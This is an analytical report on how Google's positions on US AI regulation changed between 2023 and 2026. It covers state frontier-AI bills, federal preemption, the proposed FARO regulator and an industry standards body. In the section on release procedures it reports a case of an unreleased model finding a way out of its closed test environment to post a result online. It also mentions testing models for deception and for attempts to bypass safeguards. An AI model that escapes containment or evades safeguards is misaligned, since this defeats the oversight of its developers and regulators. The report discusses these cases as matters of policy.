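Walker gave the plan its best-known wording in June 2024, when he urged the government to "make every agency an AI agency" in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024). He pointed out that there is no "Department of Engines" and no single law for all uses of electricity. IBM had used a similar phrase in July 2023, when it asked the White House science office to empower "every agency to be an AI agency", MeriTalk reported.

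Walker also endorsed five federal bills in the post, all of which a bipartisan group of senators had mentioned in its AI roadmap. He complained that US states alone had produced more than 600 AI bills, and asked for regulatory interventions "at points of actual harm, not blanket research inhibitors".

### California's SB 1047

The most important of those state bills was California's SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceeded a threshold of computing power. Developers would have to test whether these models could enable mass-casualty events, highly damaging cyberattacks or attacks on public infrastructure. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

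Google opposed the California bill in its own name. In a letter to lawmakers, quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), it said the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google and Meta also argued that the rules should focus on people who exploit AI to do harm rather than on developers, according to Fortune (2024). Google declined to comment on the whistleblower protections.

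Trade associations made a longer and harsher case. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced one joint letter to Governor Gavin Newsom in August. In another letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signatories agreed that promoting AI safety was critical, but claimed that SB 1047 demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and created liability "regardless of culpability". They also objected to requirements to identify customers and to be able to shut a model down.

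Current and former Google employees disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, a former Google researcher, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li, a former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. Google's management also opposed it, but some current and former Google DeepMind staff were among about 120 people from leading AI companies who signed a statement in favour, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

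The NZ Herald called the industry's opposition "an about-face" after its earlier requests for regulation. This is only partly true of Google. The company had long wanted federal rules for particular uses of AI, and SB 1047 was a state bill aimed at developers. But in its 2023 agenda, Google had asked for expert risk assessments and suggested extra oversight above a threshold of size or capability, and SB 1047 combined the two. Google's argument about misuse also doesn't remove the case for testing, because someone planning a mass-casualty attack is unlikely to obey rules on chatbot use, while the developer can find out beforehand whether its model would help.

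Wiener mainly argued that AI companies' existing safety commitments were voluntary, and that nobody could know who would run the companies in a few years or what pressure for profit they would face. Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons about four months after the bill's defeat, which supports his point, although that promise concerned a different risk.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on "the system's actual risks" (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). His objection resembles Walker's preference for regulating outputs and is a fair criticism of the threshold. But a regulator can't judge a new model's actual risks unless someone tests it, and testing was the bill's central requirement.

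### The AI Action Plan and federal preemption

In March 2025 Google went from opposing a single state law to asking for federal preemption, which would let federal law override state law on the same subject. The Trump administration had invited comments on the AI Action Plan it was preparing, and Google asked for federal policy that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development", keep data available for training, and build on existing regulations to take a risk-based approach to AI applications. eWeek's *Google to White House* also reported that Google asked for a framework that would supersede state rules.

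Google's reason was that differing state rules could slow innovation. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, likewise told TechTarget that state-by-state regulation creates "inconsistencies and incoherence". Google also asked the federal government to work with allied countries on "protocols and benchmarks" for frontier risks.

Google's emphasis on trade had changed since 2023, however. It now wanted "balanced" export controls that protect national security while allowing US companies to sell abroad. Fortune (2025) reported that Google, like the other big AI companies, urged the administration to revise the Biden government's "AI diffusion" rule, which limited exports of AI chips to many countries.

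The case for one national standard is reasonable, since a frontier model is the same product in every state, but it depends on Congress writing that standard. That summer Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but passed no federal standard to replace them. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had co-sponsored a five-year compromise version, turned against it because she thought Congress should pass its own protections first, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. The moratorium was also broader than Google's request in March, which concerned state laws on frontier AI.

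The Trump administration kept trying to limit state regulation, and in late 2025 the president issued an executive order to do so. By then California had passed a second frontier bill, and New York was about to follow.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). It is much milder than SB 1047, and late amendments made it milder still by cutting fines, narrowing whistleblower protections and removing third-party audits.

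Google left the public argument over SB 53 to others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) compares the leading AI companies' positions, and its entry for Google on the bill cites only TechNet, a trade group that represents the company. TechNet considered the bill too broad and warned that the required disclosures could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. The institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, is hardly neutral about regulation, but it did record Google's direct opposition to SB 1047.

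According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the association Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. Three others, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless it was amended. The analysis lists Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as a supporter. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

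New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 than the one that finally emerged. It would have stopped a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December on condition that legislators revise it. The revision removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and copied much of SB 53. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, but in most cases companies would now have to report only after harm had occurred.

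Here too, the recorded opposition came from industry groups. According to the Future of Life Institute, one group with ties to Google argued that the act was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also campaigned against it. The San Francisco Public Press traced much of the pressure on Hochul to Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Public Press did not name Google among the donors.

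An association's position suggests what its members will tolerate, but it doesn't prove that each of them agrees. Google could have publicly contradicted its associations, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did in Illinois by endorsing a bill that the main technology groups opposed. It could also have sent a letter like the one it wrote about SB 1047. By staying quiet, Google avoided responsibility for either position.

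### Which state laws did Google support?

Google wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks". A frontier AI framework is a developer's published plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. Google said the legislation also included measures such as transparency and incident reporting, but it did not name a law, state or date.

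The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies only California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted such oversight. The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the legislature in May 2026 and became law on 6 July, after Google's paper appeared. It was the first to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

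Google's support is hard to confirm for any of the three bills. The company did not respond when a reporter asked about the Illinois bill, according to a news report on longform.social, and the recorded positions on the California and New York bills are from its trade associations. Chamber of Progress opposed all three. Google may have supported one of them in private, or accepted the final texts after amendments, but it gave no name or date, so its claim is weak evidence of what it did while legislators were deciding.

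The Illinois dispute also showed a difference on audits between Google and groups that often speak for the industry. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reported that NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association called mandatory audits premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. Google's June paper proposed annual audits of the same procedural kind as those in Illinois, as part of a federal scheme.

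Google has since become more directly involved in state legislation on everyday AI products. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported in September that technology companies were trying to write chatbot safety rules that would exempt some of their key products.

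## The 2026 proposal for an industry-funded regulator of frontier AI

Google set out its most detailed plan for federal regulation in an unsigned June 2026 paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Walker (2026) introduced the paper on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describing it as a middle way between "over-regulation and no regulation".

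That month, the Trump administration was regulating frontier AI without settled rules. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), it used an export-control order to freeze the most powerful models of Google's rival Anthropic overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI agreed to limit its next model to government-vetted partners at launch to avoid a similar freeze.

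### Two kinds of AI, two sets of rules

Google wanted a new regulator for frontier models because they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It thought existing law, amended where necessary, was enough for widely deployed AI, meaning everyday applications such as chatbots that run on less capable models. It reasoned that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it.

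In 2023 Google opposed a "Department of AI" and wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields. In 2026 it kept that approach for everyday AI but made an exception for frontier AI, which poses some dangers that fall outside every agency's field.

The two categories overlap more than Google's definitions suggest, because companies also put their most capable models into popular chatbots. Both sets of rules would presumably apply to such a chatbot, but Google did not discuss this case.

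### How the FARO would work

The frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, would be a private body that sets safety and security standards for frontier models and checks that companies follow them. The industry would pay for it, so it could offer market-rate salaries to technical experts, some of whom would have security clearances. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google did not say which group would have the majority. Google wanted the board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race".

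A federal agency would supervise the FARO, and Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. Google modeled the FARO on private bodies that it said "write and enforce binding rules on their members" under a government agency's "ultimate veto".

Google's main model for the FARO is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA has power over brokerages largely because federal law requires nearly all firms that deal with the public to join. Google's other examples include the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the power grid, and the American Medical Association, which doctors can choose not to join. These bodies have very different powers, so the examples don't establish how strong the FARO would be. Google wrote that developing a frontier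 model would make a company a member, but it didn't say what law would require the company to join or what penalty it would face for breaking the rules.

### A temporary test for membership

Google was willing to start with a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations used in training, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It accepted this number only because other regulations already used it as a placeholder. It wanted NIST or the FARO to "promptly" develop a capability test instead, to check whether a model can meaningfully facilitate cyberattacks or give expert-level help with the weapons listed above.

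Google objected that a threshold based on counting operations could cover huge models with no dangerous skills and miss small, efficient ones that have them. Walker made the second point on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, telling host Kevin Frazier that smaller models were becoming increasingly capable (Frazier and Walker). Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, makes the problem worse because the new model benefits from computation that its own total doesn't include.

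This is a good argument against relying on computation alone, but a capability test has its own difficulties. A developer has to test a finished model to learn what it can do, so a rule would have to require tests of models that may turn out not to be at the frontier. The tests are also immature. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by two former government AI officials and a co-author, warns that models outgrow benchmarks, that test results have unreported uncertainty, and that a one-time certificate doesn't work for a system that keeps changing. Regulators could use computation to decide which models to test and capabilities to decide which to regulate, though they would still miss some small distilled models.

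### From safety framework to release

Suppose a lab has trained a new frontier model. Under Google's plan, its path to release would look like this:

1. The lab publishes a safety framework. This sets levels of risk and the safeguards for each, explains how the lab will protect the model from theft, and includes plans for serious incidents and internal oversight.
2. Once a year, an outside audit firm checks whether the lab has followed its framework. The auditor works from a predefined set of documents.
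3. The auditor finds, say, that the lab skipped a cybersecurity test it had promised. The lab can respond and present a plan to fix the fault before the report is final.
4. The final report goes confidentially to the FARO.
5. Before release, the lab attests to the FARO that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
6. If the model advances the state of the art in a sensitive area of national security, the lab also notifies the federal government and gives it early access.

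This is a procedural audit, so a lab with a weak framework could pass by following it faithfully. Labs also release models much more often than once a year, so for many releases the FARO would have to rely mostly on what the lab told it. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) interprets Google's plan as self-certification rather than a government power to block a release. Anthropic wants a new agency with that power, while Meta rejects any review before release.

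Some dangers also arise before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a way out of its closed test environment to post a result online. An attestation before release would come too late to prevent such an incident. A good framework could cover internal testing, but each lab would write its own framework.

Google wanted stricter checks once the FARO had validated technical standards. Labs "could be required" to submit their models to substantive audits, which would check the models against those standards.

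A company that offers a chatbot for children would face more definite duties. Google wanted federal law to require the company to take reasonable measures to display persistent disclaimers, filter out sexual and romantic content, stop the chatbot from claiming to be a person, and avoid promoting emotional dependency. The law would also ban unpredictable rewards and game-like features that encourage unhealthy use. If a child asked about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to pause and show crisis resources. Google named no agency to enforce these duties, and McQue reported that it was meanwhile seeking loopholes in state chatbot laws.

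| Part of the plan | Status |
|---|---|
| FARO standards | Binding on members, if the FARO resembles the bodies Google cited |
| Safety framework | Expected of every frontier developer |
| Annual procedural audit | Voluntary, according to Walker |
| Attestation before release | Expected, with no stated penalty for a false one |
| Early access for the government | Expected for models with advanced national security capabilities |
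| Audit of the model itself | Left for later, when it could become compulsory |
| Safety duties for children's chatbots | Binding federal law |
| Watermarks or similar marks of origin on AI-generated media | Binding federal law |

Walker described the audits as "independent, voluntary", which is hard to reconcile with a regulator modelled on bodies that enforce binding rules. Google probably meant that the audits would start as voluntary and become compulsory once standards exist, since it wrote that labs "could" hire auditors in the meantime, but it gave no date for the change. Illinois already requires outside audits of large frontier developers, so a voluntary federal scheme that overrode state law would weaken the existing rules.

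### Hassabis's stricter version

Hassabis published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. It also proposed an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA under federal oversight, but gave it a larger role than Google had. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models themselves, including for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Labs would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

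Hassabis defined frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks and did not include a temporary compute threshold. The rules could also cover foreign and openly published models. If the risks became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs, an idea missing from Google's paper. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and that the body should ideally be operating before the end of the year.

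Hassabis therefore offered a way to keep an unsafe model off the market, which Google's plan lacked, at least in its first stage. But he wrote in his own name, so his stricter terms can't count as company policy. He was also vague about when voluntary testing would end. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, criticized the plan's voluntary start and called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and for independent audits, according to Kahn.

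### Objections and Walker's replies

The most common objection to both plans is industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. FINRA's record gives this worry some support. Kahn cites a former FINRA enforcement chief who thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, although a consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved it.

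Frazier asked Walker whether the FARO might be another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat" without public oversight. Walker called this the right kind of question and said that designers should learn from existing bodies about boards, tools and incentives. He then returned to the need for scientific standards and expert staff. He named no safeguard against capture, although several were available. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) proposed a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the FARO and the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would use non-industry money to write the standards and company money to buy shared testing equipment. This split is especially useful because it would keep the industry's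 money but remove its influence over what counts as safe.

Frazier also worried that the FARO could become slow. He said the SEC had gradually tightened its control over FINRA, and asked whether the FARO might end up as another bureaucratic agency. Walker answered that experts from the cutting edge could update standards as the technology changed, whereas a law can stay fixed for years. That is a fair case for expert staff, but it doesn't address Frazier's concern that the federal supervisor might cause the delay. A stronger government veto protects better against capture but can also slow the FARO down.

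Frazier asked in his introduction whether a FARO would "even be constitutional", but he never put the question to Walker, who didn't address it. The usual concern is that Congress can't give government power to a private body without adequate public supervision. A federal veto would help address this concern, but how much would depend on the powers Congress gave the FARO and how closely the agency reviewed its decisions.

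Frazier asked whether rules shaped by today's leading labs might discourage new technical approaches. Walker said the FARO should regulate "outputs, not inputs" and let developers choose their methods. This would protect unusual designs if the standards were neutral about method, but Walker did not discuss what audits would cost a small company. Developers below the frontier would be exempt, which helps most start-ups but not one that has just built its first frontier model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, later accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

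Another problem, according to Gondwe, is that the split between frontier and everyday AI makes gradual harms easy to overlook. Most laws are designed for cases with a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution. Chatbots that summarize a local newspaper's reporting can reduce its readership and advertising income without clearly copying any one article. Software that ranks job applicants, assigns shifts and recommends dismissals can move power from workers to managers through many small decisions.

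A few days before Gondwe's article appeared, Walker had argued in general terms that existing law provides a foundation that lawmakers should update. For the workplace, Google asked for meaningful human oversight of critical employment decisions. But Google has a direct financial interest in the newspaper example, where it preferred opt-outs and voluntary deals with publishers. Gondwe's criticism is strongest here, because small publishers have little power to bargain with Google.

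Google hoped that other countries would automatically accept models the FARO had verified. Gondwe objected that these countries might inherit standards they had not helped write. Frazier asked whether anyone abroad would trust a system so rooted in the United States. Walker replied that American and international work could proceed in parallel, through existing standards organizations.

### From federal oversight to a body without it

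Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Under the plan, the SEC would supervise the body. Kahn explained this choice by writing that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations, though the federal energy regulator has a comparable role over the electricity body that Google cited. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable.

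The plan then stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

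The proposed regulator is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Reports on the proposal did not specify any enforcement powers.

Without a government supervisor, this would be self-regulation, whereas the FARO was a form of co-regulation. The companies could still agree on useful tests and prepare auditors for a later law. But no agency could overrule them, and a member that disliked a decision could leave unless bound by contract.

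### The call to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, wrote that evening that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", though the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted this as an endorsement by all four of the biggest labs. That overstates Google's support, because the only evidence of it was Hassabis's post. The post was consistent with his July essay, which had raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown.

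Neither Pichai nor Walker appears to have taken a public position on the call for the regulator. In his interview six weeks earlier, Walker favoured light regulation that would keep American models "at the cutting edge". When Frazier asked about a legally required kill switch, Walker said the aim was to build models safe enough never to need one.

In October, Pichai's public comments were about investment rather than the pace of AI development. He said that Google was moving some computing power from its cloud business to frontier research, and that frontier models were a priority it would not compromise on, according to the Chinese business news report *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发，2027年算力难以锁定* (每经网, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, but it doesn't show that he opposed one, since a company might support a joint limit and still compete hard until one exists. Kanchwala, in *We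 Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*, quoted Manyika as saying the same month that capabilities "should not outrun our ability to manage risks". Manyika came closer to Hassabis's view than Pichai did, but he was stating a general principle rather than endorsing Amodei's call.

By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Google had endorsed federal bills on AI training for workers, and in its June paper it supported writing into law a pledge to protect electricity customers from data center costs. But there is no clear public record of Pichai or Walker backing or opposing any of the frontier AI bills before Congress. In July Walker said only that Congress and the administration were working on how to combine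 the FARO with federal testing. By the end of September neither man faced much pressure to take a position, because House Speaker Mike Johnson was promising "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).
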